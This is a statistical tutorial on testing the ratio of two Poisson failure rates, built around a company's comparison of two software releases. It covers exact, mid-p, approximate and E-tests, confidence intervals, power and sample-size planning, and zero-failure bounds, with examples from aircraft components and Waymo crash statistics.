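Cousins and colleagues write the joint probability of the two counts as a product of two factors. The first is the Poisson probability of the total, which depends only on its mean, μ0 + μ1. The second is the binomial probability of how that total splits between the two counts, which depends only on the rate ratio and the known exposures. They quote Reid (1995), who wrote in *The Roles of Conditioning in Inference* that "there is no information on the ratio of rates from the total count".

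This is true only because the company doesn't know A's rate. If it knew that A fails 3 times per 10,000 hours, it would expect 6 + 3R failures in total, and a total of 15 would suggest R = 3. When A's rate is unknown, a total of 15 fits any ratio equally well. Two releases that each fail 5 times per 10,000 hours would average 15 failures in total. So would a release A that fails 1.25 times per 10,000 hours and a release B that fails ten times as often.

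The total number of failures indicates how precisely the data can measure the ratio of the rates. If B has 3 of 5 failures, 9 of 15 or 90 of 150, the observed ratio is 3 in each case, but the p-values are 21%, 3.1% and less than one in a billion. According to Cousins and Wasserman, most statisticians therefore think the total should be treated as fixed.

In *Ancillarity*, Lehmann and Scholz illustrate the reasoning with an example from the statistician David Cox. A coin toss decides which of two workers will carry out an experiment. Once we know who did it, we should judge the result by that worker's accuracy, not the average accuracy of the two, even though the other worker could have been chosen. Similarly, a company that has seen 15 failures should judge how they split between the two systems by how much a split of 15 failures typically varies, not by an average that includes trials with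 5 failures or 30.

The analogy between the coin toss and the total number of failures is imperfect. The coin toss is an ancillary statistic in Lehmann and Scholz's sense because its distribution does not depend on any unknown quantity in the model. The distribution of the total depends on the overall level of failure, which is unknown. Cousins and Wasserman still call the total ancillary, but in a looser sense, which requires only that it be uninformative about the ratio when nothing else is known about the overall level. Lehmann and Scholz also note that conditioning on an ancillary statistic can make a procedure less efficient in small samples, although the loss usually fades as the data grow.

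Treating the total as fixed, however, cannot raise the false-positive rate above the chosen level. If the test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time for each possible total, whether 10, 15 or any other, then it wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time overall. This holds even if the company did not fix the total in advance.

### Testing other ratios

A company may want to know whether B's rate is more than some multiple of A's. To test the null hypothesis R = R0, replace λ1 with R0λ0 in the formula for p. The unknown λ0 cancels again, leaving

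p = R0t1 / (t0 + R0t1)

This is the same as multiplying B's hours by R0 and testing for equal rates. The p-value is also valid for the null hypothesis that R is at most R0, because a lower ratio would make nine or more failures for B less likely.

Setting R0 above 1 can allow for unequal detection. Given the company's bounds on its detection probabilities, unequal detection alone could produce an expected ratio of up to 1.67. With R0 = 1.67, p is 5/11, or about 45%, and the chance of 9 or more failures for B is 19%. The company therefore could not rule out that unequal detection and chance together had produced the whole difference. Rejecting a ratio of 1.67 at the 5% level would have required at least 11 of the 15 failures to be B's.

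The same method tests any other value of R. A low chance of 9 or more failures is evidence that R is higher than the value tested, and a low chance of 9 or fewer is evidence that R is lower.

| Ratio tested (R0) | B's expected share of failures | Chance of 9 or more for B | Chance of 9 or fewer for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.08% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 33% | 3.1% | 99.1% |
| 1.67 | 45% | 19% | 92% |
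| 3 | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| 6 | 75% | 94% | 15% |
| 12 | 86% | 99.7% | 1.3% |

### An interval for the ratio

A confidence interval shows the company how much worse B might be, which a p-value for R = 1 does not. We can get one by testing every possible ratio and keeping those the test does not reject. For a 95% interval, we discard a ratio if either of the last two columns would be below 2.5%. Of the ratios in the table, this excludes 0.5 and 12 and keeps 1, 1.67, 3 and 6.

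We don't have to search for the exact limits by trial and error, because the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, already does this for a binomial probability. For 9 successes in 15 trials, it runs from 0.323 to 0.837. These are the smallest and largest long-run shares of failures for B that are compatible with the data. To turn them into ratios, solve the formula for p above:

R = (t0 / t1) × p / (1 − p)

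A's exposure is twice B's, so the lower limit is 2 × 0.323/0.677 = 0.95 and the upper limit is 2 × 0.837/0.163 = 10.2. Fay points out that a higher ratio always means a higher p, so an exact interval for p converts to an exact interval for the ratio. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson trace the method to a 1952 paper by Chapman.

B could be slightly more reliable than A or ten times less reliable. Failure-rate ratios near 3 fit the data much better than those near either end of that range, but a ratio of 1.5 or 6 would not be surprising. If the company would withdraw B only for doubling the failure rate, it can't decide from these data, even though the p-value is below 5%.

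The interval includes 1 even though the one-sided test rejects equal rates at the 5% level. This happens because a 95% interval with two limits leaves 2.5% on each side, and the one-sided p-value of 3.1% is between 2.5% and 5%. A company that cares only whether B is worse can put the whole 5% on one side, which gives a lower limit of 1.12 and no upper limit, in agreement with the one-sided test. It should make this choice before seeing the data, for the same reason it should choose the direction of the test in advance.

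As Cousins and Wasserman explain, "exact" means that the calculation uses the binomial distribution itself and not a large-sample approximation. It does not mean that exactly 95% of the intervals will contain the true ratio. At least 95% will, and with small counts the figure can be well above that, so the intervals are wider than they need to be.

The interval also works with zero counts. In the clover example, where the buyer found three dodder seeds and the first sample had none, the 95% interval for the ratio starts at 0.41 and has no upper limit, because a zero in the first sample is compatible with arbitrarily high ratios. The lower limit is still informative. It is below 1, so the data are compatible with the sack having become cleaner.

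### In what sense the test is the best one

The conditional test is uniformly most powerful among unbiased tests, by a theorem in Lehmann and Romano's textbook, which Fay cites. A test is unbiased if its false-positive rate never exceeds α and its power never falls below α, so it is never more likely to flag a good release than a bad one. "Uniformly" means that the conditional test has the highest power of any unbiased test for every ratio above 1 and every base failure rate, so the company doesn't have to guess how much worse B might be before choosing its test.

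The proof has three steps. The first is to show that an unbiased test rejects with probability exactly α when R = 1, whatever the common failure rate. This holds because the probability is at most α at R = 1, is at least α for any R even slightly above 1, and changes smoothly with R.

Next, let a(n) be the test's false-positive rate when the total is n, and let μ be the mean of the total. The overall false-positive rate is the average of a(n) over the Poisson distribution of the total. For this to equal α, we need

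Σ (a(n) − α) μ^n / n! = 0

This must hold for every positive μ, since the common failure rate could be anything. A power series in μ can be zero for all positive μ only if every coefficient is zero, so a(n) = α for every n. Any unbiased test must therefore have a false-positive rate of exactly α at each separate total, as if the total had been fixed in advance. The University of Toronto lecture notes *Testing composite hypotheses* (2013) distinguish this argument from the practical one that fixing the total is a convenient way to remove the nuisance parameter.

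By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the most powerful test at a fixed total and a given false-positive rate rejects the null for the results that are most probable under the alternative relative to the null. Moving one failure from A to B multiplies this relative probability by R, so if R is above 1, the test rejects for the largest counts for B. The test is the same whether R is 1.1 or 10, so it is the most powerful test against every R above 1.

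Several papers leave out the word "unbiased". Pandey and colleagues call the test "uniformly most powerful", as do *Classical and Bayesian statistical methods for low-level metrology* (2024) and *The uniformly most powerful test of statistical significance for counting-type experiments*. The claim is false without the restriction to unbiased tests, because a biased test can have a false-positive rate below α at some total counts and above α at others, stay within α overall, and have more power than the conditional test against some differences between the rates.

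The theorem's second condition matters more in practice. The proof requires a false-positive rate of exactly α at every total number of failures, but failures come in whole numbers. With 15 failures, rejecting when B has 9 or more gives a false-positive rate of 3.1%, and rejecting when B has 8 or more gives 8.8%, so no cutoff gives exactly 5%. To reach 5%, the company would have to reject whenever B had 9 or more and reject at random with probability 33.4% when B had exactly 8.

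Wellek (2020) states in *On powerful exact nonrandomized tests for the Poisson two-sample setting* that the conditional tests have optimal power only if they may decide at random at the boundary. Deciding at random can give absurd results. If neither release failed, the optimal test would still declare B worse 5% of the time, because its false positive rate must be exactly 5% at every total number of failures, including zero.

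In practice, people use the test without randomisation, because no sensible company would let a random draw decide whether to withdraw a release. B's nine failures are enough to reject in either version. But the non-randomised version is conservative, with a false-positive rate of 3.1% instead of 5% at a total of 15. At a total of one or two, it could never reject, since even two failures out of two for B would have a probability of 1/9 under the null hypothesis. The theorem does not cover it, so other tests may detect more real differences at the same false-positive level.

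## Choosing between exact, mid-p and approximate tests

Because failures come in whole numbers, the exact conditional test at the 5% level has an actual false-positive rate of 3.1% when the two systems have 15 failures in total. This rate varies irregularly with the total. It is 1.7% at 14 failures, 5.0% at 16 and 2.7% at 17.

The company doesn't know the total number of failures in advance, so its overall rate of wrong rejections is an average over the totals it might see. If both releases failed 5 times per 10,000 hours, the total would average 15 and the exact test's overall rate would be 3.1%. A test whose rate was closer to the permitted 5% would catch more bad releases.

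### Counting half of the observed result

The exact p-value adds the whole probability of the observed result to the probability of anything more extreme. The mid-p value, which the statistician H. O. Lancaster proposed, adds only half of it:

mid-p = P(more than n1 failures for B) + ½ P(exactly n1 failures for B)

For B's 9 failures out of 15, this is 0.0085 + ½ × 0.0223 = 0.020, compared with 0.031 for the exact test.

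The half comes from the randomised version of the test, which in effect counts a random fraction of the observed result's probability. *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (2026) describes the mid-p value as a smoothed version of that procedure, because it replaces the random fraction with its average. The mid-p value also averages exactly ½ when the null hypothesis is true. If the same trial were run twice with equally reliable releases and the same total, B's second count would be as likely to be above the first as below it, so the chance of a higher count plus half the chance of a tie would be ½. The exact p-value counts ties in full, so it averages more than ½.

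The mid-p test rejects more often than the exact test, but its false-positive rate can exceed the chosen level. At a total of 10 failures, it rejects when B has 6 or more, which happens 7.7% of the time if the rates are equal. Its false-positive rate can never be more than double the chosen level, because the mid-p value is always at least half the exact one. In practice the rate is much lower than that limit, because high rates at some totals are offset by low rates at others. With both releases failing 5 times per 10,000 hours, the mid-p test wrongly rejects 4.6% of the time. Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, likewise found that mid-p confidence intervals for the ratio of two Poisson means performed very well once the total was allowed to vary.

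Comparisons of two proportions, such as cure rates in two groups of patients, provide similar evidence. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) cites a study of 3,125 combinations of sample size and success probability. The mid-p test's actual false-positive rate was at or below the chosen 5% in about 90–95% of them.

### How a test can beat an "optimal" one

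If A's true failure rate is 3 per 10,000 hours and B's is 9, the exact test has a 59% chance of detecting the difference with the company's exposures, and the mid-p test has a 66% chance. This is consistent with the conditional test's optimality theorem, which covers only the version that decides borderline cases at random.

Fay and Hunsberger give an example of the randomized version for comparing two proportions. With 1 success in 6 trials against 7 in 9, the optimal test at a one-sided level of 2.5% rejects with probability 70.3%, so two researchers analysing the same data would reach opposite conclusions with probability 41.7%. Without the random draw, the exact test's false-positive rate is below the allowed 5% at nearly every total. Another test can use more of that 5% on average by exceeding it at some totals and staying below it at others.

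If a test can't make random decisions, there may be no best test. Baas, Racah and colleagues (2026), in *An Integer Programming-Based Approach to Construct Exact Two-Sample Binomial Tests*, note that the most powerful test for two proportions depends on the true success rates and the sample sizes. They used an optimisation algorithm to build a test with the highest average power that still guarantees its false-positive level. It gained up to 35% in power over Fisher's exact test, the two-proportion counterpart of the conditional test. For trials too large for the algorithm, they found that the mid-p test was the best option without that guarantee.

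### Three tests based on the normal curve

Other tests turn the counts into a score z that roughly follows the standard normal distribution when the rates are equal. The one-sided p-value is the area under the normal curve to the right of z.

The Wald test on the log ratio starts from the observed ratio of 3. A count of n has a relative standard deviation of about 1/√n, so the variance of its logarithm is about 1/n. The variances of the two logarithms add, which gives

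z = ln(observed ratio) / √(1/n0 + 1/n1)

For A and B, z = 1.099/0.527 = 2.08 and the p-value is 0.019. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.527 on the log scale, then converting back, gives a 95% interval of 1.07 to 8.4 for the ratio. If either count is zero, the logarithm is undefined and the user has to replace the zero with something like 0.5.

The score test calculates the variance as it would be if the null hypothesis were true. With n failures in total and B's share of the exposure equal to p,

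z = (n1 − np) / √(np(1 − p))

B was expected to have 5 failures and had 9, so the score test gives z = 4/1.83 = 2.19 and a p-value of 0.014, less than half the exact value. One reason is that the normal curve treats the count as continuous. The exact test includes the whole bar for 9 failures, which runs from 8.5 to 9.5, but the score test starts at 9 and leaves out the lower half. Starting at 8.5 would give 0.028. The other reason is that the true distribution is skewed, with more probability in its upper tail than the normal curve has.

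The likelihood-ratio test compares how well two explanations fit the data. The first lets each release have its own failure rate and the second gives them a common rate, under which the expected counts are e0 = 10 and e1 = 5. Then

z = √(2 [n1 ln(n1/e1) + n0 ln(n0/e0)])

The expression in square brackets is 2.23, so the data are about 9.3 (e^2.23) times as probable under the best-fitting pair of separate rates as under the best-fitting common rate. This gives z = 2.11 and a p-value of 0.017.

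### The E-test

Krishnamoorthy and Thomson proposed a test that lets both counts vary and so does not fix the total. They call it the E-test because it uses an estimated p-value. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the common failure rate by dividing all failures by all exposure. For A and B this is 15 in 30,000 hours, so A's count has an estimated mean of 10 and B's a mean of 5.
2. Measure how far apart any pair of counts x0 and x1 is, using the difference in rates divided by its estimated standard deviation:

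   T = (x1/t1 − x0/t0) / √(x1/t1² + x0/t0²)

3. Add up the Poisson probabilities of all pairs whose T is at least as large as the observed one.

The observed T is 1.85 and the one-sided p-value is 0.018.

The clover example shows why the E-test has more power. With no dodder seeds in the first sample and three in the second, the two-sided conditional test gives a p-value of 0.25 and the E-test gives 0.088. The conditional test fixes the total at three seeds and covers only the ways of dividing them between the samples. The E-test lets the total vary, using an estimated mean of 1.5 seeds per sample. With that mean, there is a 42% chance of two seeds or fewer in total. None of those results is as extreme as the observed one, so they add nothing to the p-value, which makes it smaller. For 2 seeds against 6, the two p-values are closer, at 0.289 and 0.175.

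Someone who thinks the total should be treated as fixed will object that samples with fewer seeds are irrelevant to a buyer who found three. The E-test also has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because it treats its estimate of the common rate as the true rate. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson calculated the actual false-positive rate for many combinations and found that it exceeded the chosen level only negligibly.

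They also calculated how many units of exposure each system would need for 80% power at the 5% level:

| True means per unit | Null hypothesis | Conditional test | E-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 | no difference | 95 | 89 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | no difference | 14 | 12 |
| 4 and 2 | no difference | 10 | 10 |
| 10 and 8 | no difference | 29 | 28 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | difference of at most 0.1 | 672 | 489 |
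| 4 and 1 | difference of at most 2 | 91 | 30 |

For a test of equal rates, the E-test saves little or no exposure. The large savings in the last two rows arise mostly because the two tests have different null hypotheses. The conditional test can test only ratios. In the last row, it apparently tests whether the ratio is above 3 when the true ratio is 4, while the E-test tests whether the difference is above 2 when the true difference is 3. A rough normal calculation gives 93 units for the conditional test and 31 for the E-test, close to the published figures. The E-test is the better choice if the company cares about an absolute increase in the failure rate, but these figures are no reason to expect a threefold saving when testing whether two rates are equal.

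### Actual false-positive rates under unequal exposure

Gu, Ng and colleagues (2008) compared 13 tests by simulation in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, which has the same title as Fay's later guide. For each setting, they generated 10,000 pairs of counts and recorded how often each one-sided test rejected a true null hypothesis at the 5% level. The table covers the case that matches the company's, in which the suspected system has half the exposure of the other. It gives the share of 50 settings in which a test's actual rate of false rejections fell within each range. The base rates in these settings ran from 11 to 60 failures per unit of exposure.

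| Test | 4% or less | 4% to 5% | 5% to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditional | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Mid-p | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Wald, log ratio | 0% | 42% | 58% |
| Score | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| E-test | 0% | 66% | 34% |

The exact test is clearly conservative even at these larger counts. The other tests differ only slightly, and some of those differences are noise, because each simulated rate has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

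At base rates below 10, most of the tests were conservative, but the score test and the Wald test on the log ratio rejected too often when the suspected system had less exposure. The company's release B has less exposure, so the small p-values from these two tests are somewhat suspect. The excess can be small, though. If both releases failed 5 times per 10,000 hours, the score test would wrongly reject 5.3% of the time. A simpler Wald test, on the difference in rates, rejects too often when the suspected system has more exposure. Its false-positive rate was 6% or more in 30% of the settings where that system had twice the other's exposure.

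The likelihood-ratio test had the most power, but Gu and colleagues advise caution because its false-positive rate was often above 5%. When the suspected system has less exposure, they recommend variants of the E-test that replace T with a statistic based on the log ratio or on square roots of the counts. When it has more, they recommend a simple normal test on the square roots:

z = 2 [√(n1 + 3/8) − √(ρ(n0 + 3/8))] / √(1 + ρ)

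where ρ is B's exposure divided by A's when testing for equal rates. This gives 0.019 for A and B. They did not recommend the mid-p test, which they found still conservative when failures were few.

With larger counts, the choice of test matters much less. One of their examples is a study that found 60 cases of heart disease in 51,478 person-years among women not taking hormones after menopause, and 30 in 54,309 among women taking them. Perktold, in *Statistics and inference for one and two sample Poisson rates*, ran nine two-sided tests on these counts, and all the p-values were between 0.0004 and 0.0009. (Gu and colleagues seem to have swapped the exact and mid-p results for this example, since they list the mid-p value as the larger of the two, which is impossible.)

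### Two-sided p-values

A two-sided test has to decide which results in the opposite direction are as extreme as the observed one. When the distribution is lopsided, there is more than one reasonable answer. Fay (2010), in *Two-sided Exact Tests and Matching Confidence Intervals for Discrete Data*, describes three:

- The central method doubles the smaller one-sided p-value. For A and B this gives 0.062.
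- The minimum-likelihood method adds up the probabilities of all results that are no more probable than the observed one. B's 9 failures have a probability of 2.2%. On the other side, 0 failures (0.2%) and 1 failure (1.7%) are less probable than that, but 2 failures (6.0%) are not. The p-value is 0.031 + 0.019 = 0.050, or 0.0502 before rounding, so it just misses the 5% level.
- Blaker's method adds the largest tail on the other side that is no bigger than the observed tail. Here it also gives 0.050.

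Software sometimes mixes these methods. Fay was helping to plan a study of a drug combination for a parasitic disease. An earlier treatment had caused a serious adverse event in 2 of 17,877 people, and Fay asked what would happen if the new one caused 10 in 20,000. The standard function in the statistical language R, poisson.test, gave a p-value of 0.042, which is significant at the 5% level. But its 95% interval for the ratio ran from 0.024 to 1.05, which includes 1. The function uses the minimum-likelihood method for the p-value and the central method for the interval. According to Fay (2026), in *exactci*, the version of R released in June 2026 still does this. Using one method throughout removes the contradiction:

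| Method | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 0.061 | 0.024 to 1.050 |
| Minimum likelihood | 0.042 | 0.035 to 0.942 |
| Blaker | 0.042 | 0.035 to 0.936 |

The minimum-likelihood and Blaker methods usually have more power, but Fay notes that with these methods a significant result can become non-significant after one more observation, whatever that observation is. The company also cannot halve the p-values from these methods to get a one-sided result. Half of 0.0502 is 0.025, which is below the correct one-sided value of 0.031. The central method has neither problem, and Fay and Hunsberger recommend central intervals when the analyst wants to say which rate is higher.

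### Every test on the same 15 failures

| Test | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, central | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| Exact, minimum likelihood | 0.031 | 0.050 |
| Mid-p | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| Wald, log ratio | 0.019 | 0.037 |
| Score | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| E-test, original statistic | 0.018 | 0.073 |
| E-test, score statistic | 0.018 | 0.027 |

All the one-sided tests reject at the 5% level. The exact test gives the largest p-value because it is the only one that includes the full probability of the observed result while holding the total count fixed. Only some of the two-sided tests reject, so a company could get whichever answer it wanted by choosing its test after seeing the counts.

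The two versions of the E-test differ most. The original statistic T estimates the variance from the counts, so when B has very few failures the estimate is too small and the result looks more extreme than it is. For example, T treats 1 failure for B and 9 for A as more extreme than the observed 9 and 6, but if the rates were equal, B would have at most 1 of 10 failures about 10% of the time. The two-sided p-value includes many such results, which raise it to 0.073. The score statistic does not have this flaw. With equal exposures the two statistics are identical, so the problem does not arise in the clover example.

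### Which test to fix in advance

If the company must guarantee that the test's false-positive rate is at most 5% under the Poisson model, it should use the exact conditional test. This suits decisions that someone may later challenge, such as withdrawing a release or publishing a claim that a competitor's system fails more often. In R, `poisson.test` gives the right one-sided p-value. For two-sided tests, `poisson.exact` in Fay's `exactci` package uses the central method by default and reports a matching confidence interval.

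For routine screening of many releases, the mid-p test is usually the better choice because an average false-positive rate near 5% is good enough and the extra power catches more bad releases. R Documentation's *Exact Poisson tests with Matching Confidence Intervals* gives much the same advice. It recommends setting midp=TRUE in poisson.exact to reject about 5% of the time on average, and leaving it off to guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 5%. For A and B, the mid-p interval for the ratio is 1.06 to 9.1, while the exact interval is 0.95 to 10.2.

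The E-test is most useful for questions about a difference in rates, such as whether B adds more than 2 failures per 10,000 hours. In Python, SciPy's *poisson_means_test* uses the original statistic, so it is safer for one-sided tests when exposures are unequal. R Documentation describes a similar function, *e_test*, in the package ptools, whose author is wary of using it for counts above 100.

The Wald test on the log ratio is useful for a rough check with a calculator if neither count is close to zero. The function test_poisson_2indep in the Python library statsmodels can run this test as well as the score, exact, mid-p and E-tests. By default it runs a two-sided score test, which gives a p-value of 0.028 for A and B, less than half the central exact value. The company should therefore write down the method and direction of the test along with the false-positive level, because naming only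 the function would leave the method and direction to its default settings.

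## How many failures are needed to detect a difference

The 15 failures of releases A and B were enough for the company to reject equal failure rates at the 5% level, but its trial was too small to do this reliably. With these exposures, the exact conditional test had a 59% chance of detecting a difference if B's true failure rate is three times A's, and a 25% chance if it is twice A's.

Small trials also tend to exaggerate the differences they detect. When B has half of A's exposure and there are fewer than 30 failures in total, the exact test rejects equal rates only if the observed ratio is above 2. If the true ratio is 2, every significant result from such a trial overstates it. The company can reduce both problems by working out beforehand how many failures it needs.

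### The exact power calculation

To calculate power exactly, the company adds up the probabilities of all the pairs of counts that the test would reject. It assumes a value for A's failure rate λ0 and chooses the ratio R that it wants to detect. The mean counts are then μ0 = λ0t0 for A and μ1 = Rλ0t1 for B, and

power = Σ [e^(−μ0) μ0^n0 / n0!] × [e^(−μ1) μ1^n1 / n1!]

where the sum covers every pair of counts (n0, n1) with a p-value at or below α. There are infinitely many such pairs, but most have a negligible probability, and Krishnamoorthy and Thomson stop adding terms once they fall below about one in ten million. The same sum works for other tests. Gu and colleagues use it for the mid-p and likelihood-ratio tests, changing only the p-value that decides which pairs to include. With R = 1, the sum gives the test's false-positive rate.

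The table groups the pairs of failure counts by their total. When B has half of A's exposure and three times its failure rate, each failure has a 60% chance of being B's. For each total, the table shows how many failures must be B's for the exact test to be significant at the 5% level, and the probability that B has at least that many.

| Total failures | Failures of B needed to reject | Chance of rejecting if R = 3 |
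|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 34% |
| 10 | 7 | 38% |
| 15 | 9 | 61% |
| 16 | 9 | 72% |
| 17 | 10 | 64% |
| 20 | 11 | 76% |
| 30 | 15 | 90% |

The total number of failures varies by chance. If A's true rate is 3 per 10,000 hours and B's is 9, the total follows a Poisson distribution with mean 15. Averaging the last column over that distribution gives the 59%.

Power drops from 72% at 16 failures to 64% at 17, even with more data, because the required number of B's failures goes up by one at that point. *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates* (Peña, 2012) proved that an extra failure never lowers the power of the test if borderline cases are decided at random.

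### A formula for the total number of failures

A normal approximation gives the required total directly. Write z(q) for the point that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q, so that z(0.95) = 1.645 and z(0.80) = 0.842. Let p0 be B's expected share of the failures if the rates are equal, and p1 its expected share if the ratio is R:

p0 = t1 / (t0 + t1) and p1 = Rt1 / (t0 + Rt1)

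If the rates are equal and there are n failures in total, B's count has mean np0 and standard deviation √(np0(1 − p0)). The test rejects when B's count is more than z(1−α) standard deviations above that mean. If the ratio is R, the mean is np1 and the standard deviation is √(np1(1 − p1)). For a power of 1 − β, the cutoff has to lie z(1−β) of these standard deviations below np1. Both descriptions refer to the same cutoff, so

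np0 + z(1−α)√(np0(1 − p0)) = np1 − z(1−β)√(np1(1 − p1))

Dividing by √n and solving for n gives

n = [(z(1−α)√(p0(1 − p0)) + z(1−β)√(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0)]²

The next table applies the formula to two releases with equal exposure, a one-sided α of 5% and a power of 80%. The last column assumes that A fails 3 times per 10,000 hours.

| Rate ratio (R) | B's expected share (p1) | Total failures (n) | Hours for each release |
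|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 23 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 67% | 54 | 60,000 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 153 | 204,000 |
| 1.2 | 55% | 746 | 1,130,000 |

The totals rise steeply as the ratio approaches 1. When exposures are equal and R is close to 1, both square roots are close to ½ and the formula simplifies to

n ≈ (z(1−α) + z(1−β))² × ((R + 1)/(R − 1))²

The first factor is about 6.2 for the levels used here. Halving the increase to be detected roughly quadruples the number of failures needed, from 746 for a 20% increase to about 2,700 for a 10% increase.

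The approximation slightly understates how many failures the exact conditional test needs. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's exact calculations imply expected totals of about 28, 60 and 165 failures for ratios of 3, 2 and 1.5, after rounding up to whole units of exposure. The gap is proportionally largest when the required total is small. With twice as much exposure for A as for B, the formula gives 20 failures for a ratio of 3, but the exact sum gives about 25. At the observed rates, the company would need roughly 33,000 hours of A and 17,000 of B, about two-thirds more than it had. A stricter false-positive level or clustered failures would raise these figures.

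Peña's planning method avoids the double sum. It first finds a total number of failures at which the test has, say, 89.4% power, then enough exposure for an 89.4% chance of exceeding that total. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 80%, so the plan guarantees at least that much power. Peña acknowledges that this guarantee requires much more data. By a rough normal calculation, detecting a doubling with equal exposures would take about 83 expected failures instead of 60.

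### From failures to hours

The number of failures needed, n, does not depend on A's failure rate λ0, but the hours needed to observe them do. With equal exposures, A and B together produce λ0(1 + R) failures for every hour that both run, so each release needs n/(λ0(1 + R)) hours. For a doubling at A's estimated rate, this is 54/0.0009 = 60,000 hours. If A failed only 3 times per million hours, the company would still need 54 failures but would have to run each release for 6 million hours to get them.

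How precisely we can estimate the ratio of two failure rates depends mostly on the number of failures observed, so very reliable systems are hard to compare because they fail rarely. Counting less severe failures as well helps only if their rate rises and falls with the rate of severe failures.

The hours needed also depend on A's failure rate, which the company has to guess. If it runs each release for 60,000 hours to detect a doubling, but both releases fail half as often as it assumed, it can expect only 27 failures. The power of its test will then be about 54% instead of 80%.

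The company can avoid this by fixing the number of failures instead of the number of hours. If it runs both releases side by side with the same number of agents and stops at the 60th failure, the base rate affects only how long the trial takes. The conditional test remains valid because each failure still has a 50% chance of coming from B when the rates are equal. The company must decide when to stop from the total alone, because stopping when B's share happened to look high would raise the false-positive rate.

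### When the old system has far more exposure

A company usually has much more data on the old system, A, than on its replacement, and wants to judge the replacement quickly. Extra exposure for A helps, but the benefit is limited. The following figures assume that A fails 3 times per 10,000 hours and that the aim is to detect a doubling of that rate with the same α and power.

| A's exposure relative to B's | Hours of B | Hours of A | Total failures |
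|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60,000 | 60,000 | 54 |
| 2 times | 43,000 | 87,000 | 52 |
| 5 times | 33,000 | 167,000 | 70 |
| 10 times | 30,000 | 300,000 | 108 |
| Unlimited | 27,000 | unlimited | unlimited |

If every hour costs the same, splitting the hours roughly equally between A and B is cheapest. If A's logs already exist, the company should use all of them, since they can cut the hours needed from B by more than half. However, increasing A's exposure from ten times B's to an unlimited amount saves only another 3,000 hours of B.

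The lower limit comes from the variation in B's own count. With unlimited data on A, the company would know λ0 exactly. If B fails at A's rate, its count then has some mean m, and if it fails twice as often, the mean is 2m. The standard deviations are √m and √(2m), so the two descriptions of the cutoff are now

m + 1.645√m = 2m − 0.842√(2m)

This gives √m = 1.645 + 0.842√2 = 2.84 and m = 8.0. (An exact Poisson calculation gives about 9.) B must run for long enough that a release as good as A would have about 8 failures. In the company's trial, such a release would have had 3 failures in B's 10,000 hours, so the trial could not have reliably detected a doubling even if A's failure rate had been known exactly.

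The same limit applies when Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, compares its cars with human drivers. Its explanation of statistical power uses 34 Waymo crashes in which an airbag deployed, over 71.1 million miles, and a human benchmark from 17.8 billion miles. Waymo recalculated the confidence interval with different amounts of human driving and found almost no change once the benchmark exceeded 100 million miles, because that much human driving would already include about 165 such crashes. Most of the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 34 crashes, so cutting the benchmark from 17.8 billion miles to 100 million raises the standard error of the log ratio only from 0.17 to 0.19.

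### An aircraft component

Krishnamoorthy and Thomson rework a planning problem from a 1982 paper by Shiue and Bain. A fleet of 20 planes has the current version of a component, and a fleet of 10 has a new version. Every plane will fly the same number of hours, so the current version gets twice the exposure. Laboratory tests suggest the new version fails about 2 times per 100 flying hours, and the engineers believe the current one fails twice as often. They want a 90% chance of showing that the new version is better, with a one-sided α of 5%.

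| Method | Hours for the new version | Hours for the current version | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiue and Bain's approximation | 975 | 1,950 | 98 |
| Conditional test, exact calculation | 1,013 | 2,026 | 101 |
| E-test, exact calculation | 943 | 1,886 | 94 |

The approximate plan has a true power of 88.9%, slightly below the target. The formula for n is slightly more optimistic. Treating the current version as the suspected one gives p0 = 2/3, p1 = 4/5 and a total of 93 failures, or about 930 hours for the new version.

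The E-test needs 7% fewer hours than the conditional test, which could matter if flying time is expensive, but errors in the assumed failure rates could easily matter more. If both versions failed only 80% as often as the engineers assumed, every figure for hours in the table would rise by 25%.

### What zero failures show

Suppose B had run for 10,000 hours without a failure. The probability of no failures is e^(−m) when the mean count is m, and this falls to 5% when m is 3.0. If B's true failure rate were above 3 per 10,000 hours, the chance of seeing no failures would therefore be less than 5%. In general, after zero failures, the upper 95% confidence limit for the failure rate is about 3 divided by the exposure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

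The limit of 3 per 10,000 hours happens to equal A's estimated rate. Even if the company knew A's rate exactly, 10,000 hours without a failure would therefore be only borderline evidence that B was better. The conditional test, which allows for the uncertainty about A's rate, gives a p-value of (2/3)^6, or 8.8%. B would have needed about 13,000 hours without a failure to lower the p-value to 5%.

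Waymo's *From the road* (2026), for example, covers more than 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta up to the end of March 2026. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious injury or death over the same miles, and Waymo's cars had none. If Waymo's rate equaled the human rate, the probability of no such crashes would still be e^(−1.2), or 30%. By the rule of three, the data are compatible with a rate up to 2.5 times the human one.

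By the end of June, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta and still had no serious crashes. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, at the benchmark rate of 0.22 per million miles. If Waymo's rate were the same, there would be a 15% chance of seeing none. Waymo would need to drive about 13.6 million miles without a serious crash to bring that chance down to 5%. The difference is already clear for more common crashes. Over the 8.6 million miles, human drivers would have had about 24 crashes with an airbag deployment, while Waymo's cars had 2, as inferred from the company's figures.

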